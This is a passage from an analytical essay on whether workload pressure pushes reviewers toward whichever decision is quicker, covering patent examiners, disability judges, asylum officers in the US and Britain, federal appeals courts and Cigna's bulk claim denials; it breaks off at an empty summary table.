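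Frakes and Wasserman reason that if examiners grant more patents and the average quality falls, the additional patents must be worse than average. This assumes that the patents examiners would have granted anyway did not get worse. A rushed examiner might also allow broader claims in those patents, which foreign offices would be more likely to refuse. Scrutiny would have weakened either way, but if the claims did broaden, we couldn't judge from the fall in average quality how bad the additional patents were.

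### Could something other than time explain it?

Examiners gain experience as they rise, so they might grant more because they recognize good inventions faster or because they become lax. Lemley and Sampat had earlier found that grant rates rose steadily with years of service, but they had no data on promotions. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of promotion from that of experience because examiners don't all move up after the same number of years. From GS-12 upward, grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell as examiners stayed in the same grade. After nine or more years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was over 5 percentage points lower than on arrival. The pattern at GS-12 and GS-13 is based on the minority who stay in those grades for years, but most examiners who reach GS-14 stay there for a long time.

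Grant rates were not climbing before each promotion, and the examiners promoted fastest had lower underlying grant rates than those promoted slowly, so the office doesn't seem to be promoting people just as they become more generous. Higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either, since examiners also get raises within a grade, with no cut in their time per application, and their grant rates do not keep rising.

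Lighter supervision is harder to rule out. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign off some or all of their own work. Grants also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no such authority, but supervisors may informally check a promoted examiner less. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that, if so, the extra grants might come from shirking. They reply that obviousness rejections fell more than any other kind, as expected if examiners were short of time. This only weakly supports their explanation, because someone avoiding work would presumably also drop the most laborious task first. Their better reply is that grants jump and then decline after each promotion, so supervisors would have to relax their checks each time and then gradually tighten them again, which would be odd.

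The patent office may also lean toward granting because it depends on fees. *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (Kappos, 2026) told Congress that the office receives no net appropriation and is funded entirely by fees. Kappos directed the office from 2009 to 2013 and was arguing that it should keep its power to set them. An allowed application brings in a fee when the patent issues and more fees if the owner renews it. Frakes and Wasserman have argued in other work that this gives an office short of money a reason to grant, especially as it can never reject an applicant for good. Rejections can also bring in fees, though, because an applicant who fights one pays for continued examination. The fee incentive applies to the office as a whole, and promotion doesn't change how an individual examiner earns counts or bonuses. Fees could therefore raise grant rates at every grade, but they don't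 explain well why an examiner's grant rate would jump after a promotion.

### Drug patents and the two extra hours

*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, a working paper by Frakes and Wasserman (2020), repeated the test on drug patents, this time with the exact date of each promotion. A drug company usually patents the active ingredient first, then seeks "secondary" patents on features such as the dosage or whether the drug comes as a capsule or a gel. These secondary patents can delay cheaper generic versions.

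After an examiner was promoted, the secondary patents they granted were 10 percentage points less likely to be valid, by the markers of validity that Frakes and Wasserman used. Patents on active ingredients showed no such drop. Frakes and Wasserman had predicted this difference, because examiners can search for a chemical structure quickly and have clearer rules for judging whether it is new and not obvious. The difference fits the threshold formula, in which losing time matters most where rejecting takes the most extra work.

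The drop in validity disappeared within a year, which may mean that examiners adapt to having less time and that the lasting damage is small. Frakes and Wasserman suggest instead that examiners may keep improving with practice and that each promotion sets them back. In that case, they would have done even better without the cut in time. In a separate comparison across grades, they estimate that 50 percent more time would lower the share of invalid secondary patents by 10 percentage points.

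In February 2010 the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the researchers' marker of validity jumped. Because this change had nothing to do with rank, it helps rule out supervision, pay and selection as explanations. However, in the same year the office also began giving partial credit for final rejections and revised examiners' performance appraisals. The jump could therefore reflect both the extra time and the extra credit for rejecting.

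### A shorter search or a reluctance to write?

With less time, examiners could grant more patents because they stop searching sooner, or because they hesitate to write up defects they have found or suspect. Frakes and Wasserman have some evidence on searching. In the average issued patent, the examiner supplied 55 percent of the earlier documents cited, and the applicant supplied the rest. The examiner's share was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 2 points lower after allowing for years of service.

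They call this a crude measure of search. Examiners tend to base rejections on documents they found themselves, so an examiner who searched as hard as ever but wrote fewer rejections might also cite fewer of her own documents.

Obviousness made up about 45 percent of the types of rejection an application received, and its share fell by 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14. Rejections on other grounds leveled out at promotions but did not fall. If examiners were only searching less, novelty rejections should have fallen too, since they also depend on finding an earlier document. They didn't, which suggests that the work of combining several documents into an argument matters. But a single document that covers the whole invention may also be the easiest kind to find in a hurry.

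The drug results are ambiguous in the same way, because active ingredients are easier both to search for and to argue about. All these findings are also consistent with examiners simply not having enough time to write up the defects they know about.

A better test would also count wrongful rejections, which should fall if examiners set a higher threshold for rejecting but not if they search for less time. Whether they fell could be checked by looking at how applications rejected in the United States fared at foreign patent offices, but the 2017 article uses foreign outcomes only for patents granted in the United States.

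### Are the extra patents bad patents?

Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly. But if junior examiners reject too much, the same figures could mean that promoted examiners make better decisions. The foreign outcomes count against this reading, since better judgment should not produce patents that fare worse abroad. They don't prove that the extra patents were invalid, though, and Frakes and Wasserman claim only that these patents are more questionable than usual.

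People disagree about how many American patents are bad. GAO reports that, by the patent office's own figures for fiscal year 2023, 84 percent of patents met all four legal requirements the office tracks, so about one in six failed at least one. The office sets goals only for each requirement separately, and compliance with each ran from 92 to 98 percent. Critics point instead to the courts, which find about 40 percent of litigated patents invalid, according to one study GAO cites. Neither figure settles the question, because the first comes from the office's assessment of its own work and the second, like Lemley's, covers only patents that ended up in court.

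Scholars also disagree about how much a bad patent matters. Lemley argued that because so few patents are ever litigated or licensed, it is cheaper to let courts examine those few closely than to give examiners more time for every application. Frakes and Wasserman calculated in 2017 that giving every examiner as many hours as a GS-7 examiner gets would save more in litigation than it added to the payroll. For drugs, they also counted lower prices as a benefit. They estimate that giving examiners 50 percent more time per review for one year would bring generic competition forward by a total of 18.5 years, or about one year for each of 19 drugs.

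These calculations are rough, and Frakes and Wasserman do not conclude from the promotion data that the office has struck the wrong balance. With a fixed budget, if examiners spend more hours on each application, they decide fewer of them, and inventors whose patents deserve approval wait longer.

### Higher output goals since October 2025

Since these studies, the office has matched examination hours to a new classification of technologies and begun giving extra time for features such as more than 20 claims, according to Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing*. A given promotion may therefore have a different effect today from the one in the table.

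Since October 2025, the patent office has required examiners to meet 100 percent of their output goals, up from 95 percent, to be rated "fully successful." Output now makes up 40 percent of an examiner's overall rating, up from 30. The office also raised the goal for its highest grade, GS-15, by about 7 percent. Examiners had less power to resist because the government had removed their union rights shortly before (Patently-O, 2025).

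An examiner who was just meeting the old standard would have about 5 percent less time per application under the new one. In the promotion data, time cuts of 10 to 15 percent were associated with increases of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points in the grant rate. If examiners responded in proportion, the new standard would raise the grant rate by about one percentage point.

Other parts of the plan could offset this. USPTO raised the weight of quality in an examiner's rating from 30 to 40 percent. Supervisors must now look over every first action by a senior examiner before it goes out, including any claims marked as allowable, and must do at least four in-depth reviews of each examiner per quarter instead of two. Examiners are therefore more likely than before to face consequences for a careless allowance.

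*As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reported that some examiners expect quality to slip. People GAO interviewed a year later, including the examiners' union and former officials, worried about quality and colleagues leaving. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports that the backlog fell from about 838,000 applications in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, while the average wait for a final decision grew by 11 percent.

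*The Third Way* (Crouch, 2026) charts the allowance rate by the date of the examiner's last action, which would show a change in behavior sooner than counting patents as they issue. The chart ends in June 2025, three months before the new goals took effect, so it can't show whether grants have risen since then.

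## Do disability judges award benefits because denials take longer to write?

Judges who hear appeals over American disability benefits have an annual production goal that counts denials and awards equally, but a denial usually takes longer to write, and only the claimant can appeal. Some judges and scholars conclude that the goal pushes judges toward awards. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a similar effect on patent examiners, because judges seldom write their own decisions and because awards became much less common while the goal stayed in place.

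### How a hearing works

To qualify for disability benefits, adults must have a medical condition that prevents any substantial paid work and has lasted at least a year, or is expected to last that long or end in death. State examiners decide each claim first and reject about two-thirds, according to the Associated Press (2013). Claimants can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge after two rejections in most states, and after one in the rest. The Social Security Administration employs these judges, but they decide cases independently.

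As GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) explains, the judge reads the file, including any new evidence, and usually holds a hearing. Medical experts may testify about the claimant's condition and vocational experts about which jobs the claimant could still do, but nobody represents the government.

The claimant has to prove the disability, so a judge who finds too little evidence should deny the claim. Unlike a patent examiner, a judge who runs out of time to read a file therefore doesn't have to award benefits.

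After deciding a case, the judge usually sends instructions to a decision writer, generally an attorney or paralegal. The instructions must give the judge's reasoning on each issue and cite the evidence for it, according to *Decision-writing Backlog in the Office of Hearings Operations* (2019), an audit by the Social Security Administration's inspector general. The writer's draft must then give an adequate rationale for every finding. These requirements apply to both awards and denials, but a denial may also have to withstand a challenge before the agency's Appeals Council and then in federal court.

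Judges can use some faster procedures only when they award benefits. The agency's hearings manual lets them announce a fully favorable decision at the hearing and then issue a written decision that refers to it. They can also award benefits without a hearing if the file already proves the case.

For several years from November 2007, senior attorneys in the hearing offices could issue fully favorable decisions without a judge. They closed 53,253 cases this way in fiscal year 2011. The agency wound the program down after its quality reviewers began agreeing with far fewer of the attorneys' decisions.

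### The judges' complaint

In 2007 the Social Security Administration told judges to close 500 to 700 cases a year, counting dismissals as well as decisions. In the memo announcing the goal, the agency warned them not to award or deny benefits just to reach it. GAO found that in each of the three preceding years, fewer than half of all judges had closed at least 500 cases, although its figures include judges who worked only part of the year.

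The judges' union sued Social Security in April 2013, calling the goal an illegal quota that sometimes led judges to award benefits they might otherwise deny (Ohlemacher, 2013, *Judges sue Social Security over case 'quotas'*). Randall Frye, the union's president, told reporters that an award might take three pages and a denial 15 or 20. But the AJC, an Atlanta newspaper, reported that Frye had never awarded benefits to save time and couldn't name a judge who had. His members had told him instead that they weren't reviewing all the evidence. Michael Astrue, who had run the agency until that year, replied that the union was trying to avoid accountability.

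Warshawsky and Marchand generalized the complaint, arguing that judges have more reason to award benefits than to deny them because a denial can go to court and requires full documentation, which takes longer. Their evidence included a television interview with Frye and a colleague and an email from the agency's inspector general to congressional staff, so the argument depends partly on the word of people who were suing over the goal.

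The law professor Richard Pierce explained the high award rates differently in a 2011 article for the Cato Institute. Many claims depend on pain, anxiety or depression, which no objective test can confirm or refute. Awards are also final in practice, and the agency has little power over the judges. Pierce describes a judge whose output stayed below the agency's minimum for two and a half years after a warning. When the agency tried to remove him, the board that decides such cases refused.

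By the time of GAO's study, the agency had gained some leverage over judges who ignored its production goal, since it could restrict a judge's telework for scheduling too few hearings. Of the 54 judges GAO surveyed in six offices, 47 thought the agency emphasized productivity too much.

### What Congress heard in 2013

Two months after the union sued, current and former Social Security judges testified before a House subcommittee. Larry Butler, a judge in Florida, said the agency had been "paying down the backlog" for six years. In a written statement, Butler (2013) asked whether managers had intentionally made this a policy or implicitly approved it.

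The hearing transcript, *Oversight of Rising Social Security Disability Claims* (House Oversight Committee, 2013), contains more specific accusations. Butler said that the agency had sent cases from around the country to a judge in Oklahoma City who awarded benefits in 90 percent of them. Drew Swank, a former Social Security judge, said that a paid claim goes away without complaint, while a denied one returns as an appeal or a new application. This resembles Prendergast's model of one-sided complaints.

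J.E. Sullivan, another former judge, complained mostly that managers cared only about how quickly judges signed decisions, which she said led to high rates of error. Those errors could include wrongful denials as well as wrongful awards. When the chairman asked how judges came to feel pressure to approve, Swank asked to change the question slightly and discussed other features of the system, such as a rule against judges reporting lawyers' misconduct to state bars.

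Glenn Sklar, the official in charge of hearings, answered that the agency had cut waiting times by hiring more than 800 judges and adding support staff. It had also improved training and limited each judge to fewer than 1,000 cases a year. A new unit was checking a sample of awards before payment, and the Appeals Council was sending fewer cases back to judges. Sklar also pointed out that examiners initially deny most claims, according to the Associated Press, but those denials don't show how judges treat the claims that reach them.

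The agency's data showed errors in 22 percent of cases decided in 2011. Sklar said that some of these errors were procedural and that fewer than 10 percent of decisions were wrong. Neither figure separates awards from denials.

### How much extra work falls on the judge?

Denials are longer than awards, but usually by much less than Frye suggested.

| Source of the estimate | Pages in an award | Pages in a denial |
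|---|---|---|
| Frye, 2013 | 3 | 15–20 |
| Inspector general's sample, 2011 | 11 | 17 |
| Inspector general's sample, 2017 | 13 | 20 |
| Agency records, 2012 | 13 | 18 |
| Agency records, 2018 | 16 | 19 |

Each of the inspector general's samples contained 100 awards and 100 denials. The auditors replaced any award that relied on an oral ruling and did not explain the case, so their averages leave out some of the shortest awards. Frye may have had those short awards in mind.

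The agency also tracks how long writers take on each type of decision. In May 2017, they averaged 3.03 hours on a fully favorable decision. The slowest category took 14.63 hours, but it covers only denials and partial awards in which drug or alcohol addiction was material, so it doesn't show how long an ordinary denial takes.

The writer spends most of these hours and doesn't choose the outcome. The agency compares each writer's speed with past averages for the same type of decision, so it expects a denial to take longer than an award.

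For the written decision, the judge mainly writes the instructions and edits the draft. Judges closed about two cases a day in fiscal year 2018, or roughly one every four working hours. When the agency introduced a simpler template for fully favorable decisions in June 2018, informal feedback suggested that it saved writers 30 minutes and judges 15. A 15-minute difference might sway a judge in a doubtful case, but it is far smaller than the gap in writers' hours.

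Some judges also pass part of their work to the writers. In 32 of the 76 interviews SSA OIG conducted, people reported problems with judges' instructions, which sometimes gave too little detail for the writer to know the judge's reasons. A judge who leaves out the reasons can deny a claim with little more effort than awarding it.

When there weren't enough writers, decisions piled up. About 75,000 cases were waiting for a written decision at the end of fiscal year 2017, and the agency used 342,000 hours of overtime on writing the following year. It also held days on which staff across the country wrote only fully favorable decisions, which are quicker to write. Judges had already decided these cases, so the practice changed which claimants waited longest without affecting who won.

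A writing backlog could still affect judges' choices, because a case presumably counts toward the annual goal only once the decision goes out. If so, a judge who is short of the goal in September has some reason to prefer decisions that writers can finish quickly.

Skipping the hearing saves the judge more time than shortening the written decision. Warshawsky and Marchand cite a judge who decided nearly 70 percent of his cases without a hearing and denied only 6 percent of claimants. Another awarded benefits without a hearing in 7,000 cases. If judges award benefits to save effort, these examples suggest they are avoiding hearings and long files rather than long written denials.

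### Judges who decide more cases

Nakosteen and Zimmer found that disability judges who decided more cases also approved a larger share of them. Similarly, the inspector general found that eight of the 12 judges with the lowest award rates decided fewer cases than their peers.

A heavy workload could cause judges to award benefits more often, but awarding benefits more often could also let them finish more cases. Suppose an award takes two hours of a judge's time, a denial takes four, and each judge works 1,600 hours a year. A judge who awards benefits in 80 percent of cases will decide about 667 cases a year, while one who awards them in 40 percent will decide 500. The more generous judge decides more cases even though neither changed any decisions to save time. The tendency of lenient judges to take on larger caseloads would strengthen this correlation between award rates and cases decided.

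An internal agency memo from 2012 comes closer to showing harm. It reported that the quality of judges' awards tended to fall as they decided more cases. In a separate review of 1,022 randomly selected decisions from 2009 and 2010, agency reviewers were 40 percent more likely to disagree with an award than with a denial. This suggests that, in the reviewers' judgment, wrongful awards were a bigger problem than wrongful denials. But a naturally careless judge might be both fast and generous under any production goal, so these findings don't show that the goal caused the bad awards.

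Following the same judges as their workload changed would be more informative. Between 2015 and 2017, the agency raised the number of hearings it expected judges to schedule from 40 a month to 45 and then 50, but judges held about 1.7 hearings a day in each fiscal year from 2016 to 2018. Because their workload barely changed, even a careful comparison of award rates over those years would reveal little about time pressure.

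### Why awards became less common after 2008

Between 2008 and 2014, the share of appeals that ended in an award fell from over 70 percent to around 50 percent, while the initial approval rate among state examiners rose from 35 to 38 percent. These figures come from *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Hilary Hoynes, Nicole Maestas and Alexander Strand.

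They attribute about a third of the fall to new judges and new training. From 2009 to 2011 the agency retrained existing judges in its policies, and starting in 2010 it trained new judges with the same materials. Judges could also use new software to look up agency policy and compare their decisions with those of their peers.

Judges appointed in 2007 or earlier approved about 68 percent of cases in 2007 and about 49 percent in 2016. Those appointed in 2013 started at about 40 percent and stayed close to it. In 2016 both groups worked under the same production goal, yet their award rates differed by about 8 percentage points. Since hearing offices generally assign cases at random, much of that gap probably reflects how the judges applied the rules.

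The other two-thirds of the fall is harder to explain. Warshawsky and Marchand point to congressional inquiries and newspaper reports about judges who approved nearly everyone. One judge in Huntington, West Virginia, approved 1,280 of the 1,284 cases he decided in 2010. They also suspect that the recession brought in more claims from people who were out of work but not disabled. The steady rate of initial approvals counts somewhat against this, because weaker claims should have led state examiners to refuse a larger share of applicants too.

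The overall award rate may have fallen partly because senior attorneys, who could only approve claims, went from 53,253 decisions in fiscal year 2011 to 1,872 in 2014. But the average award rate among judges alone also fell, from 70 percent in 2008 to 54 percent in 2014. The end of the attorneys' program should have raised the judges' rate, because the clearest awards went back to them.

At the 2013 hearing Thomas Sutton, who represented claimants' lawyers, argued against the union by saying that awards had fallen ever since the agency introduced its goal in 2007. He also cited a study by Harold Krent for ACUS that found no evidence that production goals had biased judges toward awards.

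The goal didn't keep award rates from falling, but they might have fallen further without it. The pressure on judges may also have eased, since they closed 2.07 cases a day in fiscal year 2014, down from 2.41 in 2012. But if denials take longer, judges may have slowed down because they were denying more claims.

### Wrongful denials and long waits

Critics of the judges often point out that state examiners have already refused these claimants, usually twice. Warshawsky and Marchand add that agency reviewers found more than 97 percent of state decisions accurate. But a state refusal and a judge's later award can both be right, because the judge may see different evidence. Sutton told the subcommittee that state examiners never meet the claimant and often fail to obtain all the medical evidence, and that some people develop new illnesses while they wait.

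Warshawsky and Marchand estimate that unwarranted awards made between 2005 and 2014 will cost more than $72 billion over the claimants' lifetimes. They presumed that decisions were wrong if they came from judges with unusually high or low award rates, including all judges who approved more than 80 percent or less than 20 percent of claims. The estimate shows how much money is at stake if those decisions were wrong, but it can't establish that they were.

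There are unusually strict judges as well as lenient ones. Sutton cited figures from Krent's study showing that 3 percent of judges awarded benefits to fewer than 24 percent of claimants, while 2 percent awarded them to more than 82 percent. Claimants whom a strict judge wrongly turns down can appeal, but they may go without benefits for years in the meantime.

Long waits do harm even when the final decision is right. In 2007, the average wait for a hearing was 512 days, and more than 63,000 people had waited over 1,000. Thomas Snook, one of the judges who criticized the agency, said his uncle won benefits only after he had died, five years after applying. According to GAO, 1.2 percent of people who appealed between fiscal years 2008 and 2019 died before a final decision. From 2014 to 2019, 1.3 percent went bankrupt while waiting. Both figures include people who would have lost their appeals.

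Lowering the production goal would give judges more time for difficult denials, but it would also lengthen the queue unless the agency hired more judges. Pierce saw a similar problem with sending government lawyers to argue against claimants, since each hearing would take longer.

At the end of fiscal year 2020, more than 418,000 disability cases were waiting for a hearing, and the average wait was about a year. Each judge's goal was still 500 to 700 cases a year, although the average case file had grown fivefold since 2007. GAO recommended that the Social Security Administration regularly review whether its expectations were reasonable, and the agency generally agreed.

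## What happens where refusing is the quicker answer?

If the effort of rejecting pushes busy reviewers toward approval, reviewers who can reject faster than they can accept should drift toward rejection. General leniency would not produce this reversal. In the threshold formula, the extra hours for a rejection become negative, so the busier the reviewer is, the less certain she needs to be before rejecting. For example, if rejecting saves two hours and both kinds of mistake matter equally to her, she rejects anything more likely bad than good when she has time to spare. When an hour of her time is worth a fifth of the harm of a mistake, she rejects once the chance that an item is bad reaches 30 percent.

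This prediction can be examined most directly in United States asylum offices. Appeals courts and health insurers are two more cases, and the British asylum system is a contrast because granting may have been quicker there.

### Why granting asylum takes longer than referring a case

People already in the United States can apply for asylum at a regional office of U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). An officer interviews the applicant and recommends a decision, which a supervisor must approve. If the office doesn't grant asylum and the applicant has no valid visa, it refers the case to an immigration court. The applicant then faces deportation proceedings, but a judge considers the claim from scratch.

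The New York office granted asylum to 5 percent of applicants in fiscal year 2020. In *A Fiefdom on Long Island*, written for a legal clinic at Brooklyn Law School, Ahmed, Crim and Rafsanjani investigated why. They interviewed 11 former asylum officers (eight of whom had worked in New York), a former immigration judge, 22 lawyers and seven asylum seekers. One chapter is titled "It Takes Less Time to Refer Than to Grant."

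To grant asylum, an officer has to establish every element of the claim. The applicant must have suffered persecution, or fear it, because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. He must normally have applied within a year of arriving, and nothing else may disqualify him. To refer the case, the officer only has to show that one element is missing.

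Former officers said that grants required longer interviews and more research. Supervisors sent grants back for more explanation and sometimes made the officer interview the applicant again. One officer said that nobody had to justify a referral beyond the legal minimum.

Referrals were fastest when the officer found the applicant not credible. Several former officers said they needed three material inconsistencies in the applicant's account, and one admitted relying more on credibility because decisions based on it were quicker to write. Lawyers complained that some of the inconsistencies were trivial. In one case, the applicant placed an event on the night of December 31, while a supporting statement placed it on the morning of January 1.

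New York officers typically interviewed two or three applicants a day from Monday to Thursday and wrote their decisions on Friday. They received the files only on the morning of the interview, and one said the office allowed about 20 minutes to read each one. Officers who fell behind risked bad reviews or dismissal, and one took sick days to catch up.

Too little time could limit the number of grants here, just as it limits rejections elsewhere. Suppose an officer has eight hours on Friday to write ten decisions, and a referral takes her half an hour but a grant takes two hours. She can finish all ten only if she grants no more than two.

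Those writing times are invented, because Ahmed and colleagues don't give hours for either outcome. The actual difference in writing time may be smaller. According to a study of the Boston asylum office by Gorrivan, Hogan and colleagues (2022), officers must write a decision of three to five pages whether they recommend a grant, a denial or a referral. An applicant may receive only a sentence or two of explanation, but the officer still has to write up the case for the supervisor.

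Any later dispute adds no work for the officer, because the immigration courts belong to a different department. Those courts had a backlog of more than 2 million cases in September 2023, so a referral that saves the officer an afternoon can leave the applicant waiting for years and require a judge to hold a full hearing.

### How often judges granted the referred cases

Immigration judges granted asylum in 76 percent of the cases that asylum officers had rejected, according to figures from TRAC, a research group that tracks the immigration courts. Ahmed and colleagues, who cite these figures, argue that the applicants had valid claims from the start. One lawyer described a New York judge who was angry to receive an obviously valid case and granted it in five minutes.

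As with disability appeals, though, judges may see different evidence than officers did, so the 76 percent doesn't measure officers' mistakes. The figure is also national, so it can't show that the New York office makes more mistakes than others. If New York refers more valid claims to save time, judges should grant a larger share of its referrals than of other offices' referrals, but Ahmed and colleagues don't make that comparison.

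The work each answer takes also changes when a case reaches court. According to one lawyer, a judge who denies asylum has to give reasons, whereas the asylum office tells applicants almost nothing about why it referred them to court. Judges could therefore be granting some claims because denying them takes more work. But a government lawyer cross-examines the applicant in court, which should make it harder for a weak claim to succeed.

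### Why asylum offices differ so much

According to USCIS figures compiled by Gorrivan and colleagues, grant rates between January 2016 and September 2019 ranged from 10.6 percent in New York to 52.4 percent in San Francisco. Officers everywhere apply the same law, so effort alone can't explain the gap unless New York officers have less time than officers elsewhere or face more work when they grant.

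The Newark office assigns cases in advance, so officers can read the files before the interview, and San Francisco has someone else run the security checks. Supervisors may also make granting harder in some offices. Gorrivan and colleagues put supervisors first among their explanations for Boston's low grant rate. An officer whose supervisor dislikes a proposed grant may have to do more research, repeat the interview and rewrite the decision, with no extra time. A returned case also lowers the officer's performance score.

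A supervisor who distrusts asylum seekers can therefore discourage grants without forbidding them, because sending grants back to a busy officer makes them too time-consuming. Several former New York officers said that the pressure to refer came more from the demand for speed than from any instruction not to grant. Their accounts support the effort explanation, but they are limited evidence because the officers were anonymous and had left the job, some after being fired, and a clinic that represents asylum seekers made the accounts public. The office's director did not respond to a request for comment.

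Ahmed and colleagues also describe causes that have little to do with effort. In 2012, an investigation exposed law firms that had helped Chinese applicants invent asylum claims. When a new officer later asked why New York granted so few cases, a senior officer sent him a news article about the investigation. Former officers and lawyers said the office remained unusually preoccupied with fraud.

Some applicants also want a referral, because long-term residents can ask an immigration judge for a form of relief called cancellation of removal but must first file for asylum to get before a judge. New York often set aside one day a week for these applicants, with four to six interviews instead of the usual two or three. They would then make up roughly 40 percent of the week's interviews. Even if the office granted none of them asylum, excluding them would raise a 5 percent grant rate to only about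 8 percent.

The director of the Boston office gave the same explanation when Gorrivan and colleagues asked why it had granted only 15 percent of applications from 2015 to 2020, compared with 28 percent nationally. She also said that the pandemic had restricted interviews, so the office had concentrated on cases it could decide without them. Gorrivan and colleagues replied that the pandemic couldn't explain low rates before 2020 and that no data showed Boston receiving an unusual share of cancellation cases. Their first point is convincing, but the second leaves the question open, since they had no data showing that Boston's share was normal either.

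They also compared Boston with Newark, which handled the same region until Boston opened in 2015.

| Applicant's country | Decisions in Boston | Granted in Boston | Decisions in Newark | Granted in Newark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | 1,539 | 13% | 4,386 | 25% |
| Uganda | 469 | 21% | 87 | 38% |
| Angola | 253 | 2% | 75 | 17% |
| Turkey | 167 | 59% | 1,666 | 86% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 163 | 4% | 141 | 33% |
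| Egypt | 151 | 44% | 1,593 | 72% |
| Cameroon | 64 | 48% | 217 | 44% |

Across the 12 countries Gorrivan and colleagues list, Boston granted about 19 percent of cases. If it had granted each nationality at Newark's rate, it would have granted about 35 percent. The mix of nationalities therefore doesn't explain Boston's low rate in these cases, although the researchers chose some of the countries because those countries showed a contrast. Applicants from the same country may also have had different reasons for filing.

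The comparison doesn't show whether Boston's officers were short of time, suspicious or both. Gorrivan and colleagues couldn't get any current or former Boston officers to talk to them, and the former officer who told them it was "always easier to refer" had worked elsewhere.

### Britain's falling grant rate

In Britain, caseworkers at the Home Office, the interior ministry, decide the same kind of claim. They too work under heavy pressure for output, but granting asylum may have been quicker for them than refusing it. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that inspectors examined 102 cases and found 11 that had gone through a "streamlined" process. Many of those files contained no minute explaining the decision. The report describes a "streamlined grant process", which suggests that all 11 were grants. If so, they made up a third of the 33 grants in the sample.

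The Home Office responded that staff had recorded their reasons elsewhere in the casework system and that it had stopped using the process for adults in August 2025. Caseworkers' answers to a survey by the inspectorate also suggest that refusals were harder. While 38 percent agreed that their training had equipped them to write grants effectively, only 26 percent said the same about refusals. But caseworkers seldom saw the later consequences of a refusal, because the Home Office's computer system couldn't show their units how appeals had ended.

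If granting was quicker, pressure for output should have led to too many grants, and one finding seems to confirm this. In August and September 2025, a Home Office casework team checked 47 grants from a group of 348. It concluded that 37 of them (79 percent) lacked enough evidence for a decision and so were likely to be wrong.

Those 47 grants probably weren't typical. Home Office assessors routinely check decisions, and in about 3,000 checks over the year to October 2025 they judged the outcome probably wrong in only 6 percent. If 40 percent of those decisions were grants, only about 15 percent of grants would have been wrong even if they accounted for every wrong decision. Tuckett questions the reliability of the department's quality checks, but the checks would have to miss most errors for 79 percent of grants to be wrong.

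British caseworkers also made bad refusals. Of the refusals that a Home Office review unit withdrew in 2024 before they reached a tribunal, 74 percent were incorrect or partly flawed. Tribunals allowed 39 percent of asylum appeals in 2025, according to the Welsh Refugee Council's *Asylum in the UK*. Errors in both directions fit better with rushed or inexperienced work than with caseworkers only granting doubtful claims to save effort, because that should have made wrongful refusals rarer. The Home Office hired more than 800 caseworkers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires, and by 2025 about 42 percent of caseworkers were leaving each year.

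The national grant rate fell, the opposite of what was predicted. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026) shows it dropping from a peak of 77 percent in the year to September 2022 to 48 percent in the year to June 2025 and 38 percent a year later. In the latest year, 115,872 people received an initial decision, more than four times the annual average from 2010 to 2019.

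Changes in the law and in claimants' countries explain at least part of the fall. EIN, a British immigration-law website, attributed the drop below 50 percent largely to the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, which requires stronger proof from claimants. The grant rate for Syrians dropped from 98 to 10 percent in one year, after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The rate for Afghans fell from 51 to 34 percent during 2025, according to the Home Office, even though the Taliban remained in power. Rates also fell for most of the other large nationalities, so a change in the mix of nationalities can't explain the whole decline.

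The falling grant rate doesn't rule out an effect of effort. The rate dropped by 39 percentage points, and a change that large could hide even an effect as big as the one Frakes and Wasserman found among patent examiners. As with disability judges, approvals might have fallen further without the pressure for output. Comparing units within the Home Office would be more informative, because one used the streamlined process regularly and another never did. If effort mattered, the first unit should have granted more claims from the same nationalities in the same months.

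### Appeals courts with too many cases

A sudden surge in cases in American courts is a better test of time pressure. Someone who loses a civil case in a federal trial court can ask an appeals court to reverse the ruling. Judges who reverse have to find an error and explain it, while those who affirm can largely accept the trial judge's reasoning, so affirming is presumably quicker. Affirming refuses the appeal but approves the original ruling, so the prediction is that busy judges will choose the answer that takes less work, whether it counts as a refusal or an approval.

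After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government sped up deportation cases, and tens of thousands of immigration appeals went to two federal appeals courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Their caseloads rose by more than 40 percent, while those of the other circuits changed little. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found that the two courts then began to reverse trial judges less often in unrelated civil appeals.

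The design avoids several of the problems with the asylum studies. The courts had no say in the policy that caused the surge, so judges who liked to affirm couldn't have produced it by taking more cases. The immigration appeals also bypassed the trial courts, so they didn't affect how trial judges handled the civil cases. Those civil cases covered subjects from civil rights to copyright, which makes it unlikely that a change in one area of law caused the drop. Huang left out criminal and prisoner appeals because the law on them had recently changed.

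Huang found that the Second Circuit also reversed less often during an earlier shortage of judges, when five of its 13 seats were vacant. This makes it less likely that something specific to the immigration surge explains the result.

Huang interprets the pattern as greater deference, with busy judges becoming more willing to leave a trial judge's ruling alone. The reversal rate can't show whether judges required stronger grounds to reverse or spent less time looking for errors, or whether their decisions got worse.

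### Denying insurance claims in bulk

A company can also deliberately make refusing very quick. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that doctors at the American health insurer rejected patients' claims without opening the files. Their report drew on internal documents and former Cigna executives. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them.

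This shows how little work a refusal can take, but not that saving the doctors' time caused the refusals. An insurer also saves money by refusing a claim, so it has a reason to want refusals however long they take. To separate the two motives, one would need to know how the same doctors decided similar claims when they had to read the file before refusing.

The doctors may also have trusted whatever system selected the claims. Patients in a California lawsuit allege that Cigna unlawfully used an automated tool to deny their claims. In October 2026 they asked the court to let them sue as a class of 3 million people, arguing that this was the only realistic way to handle the case (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). A successful class action could make bulk refusals expensive for the company, but it would not add work for the doctors who click to deny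 claims.

### Saving effort or following the burden of proof?

The flooded appeals courts fit the prediction best, and the New York asylum office has the most detailed account of how it might work.

| Where | Quicker answer | What happened under time pressure | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
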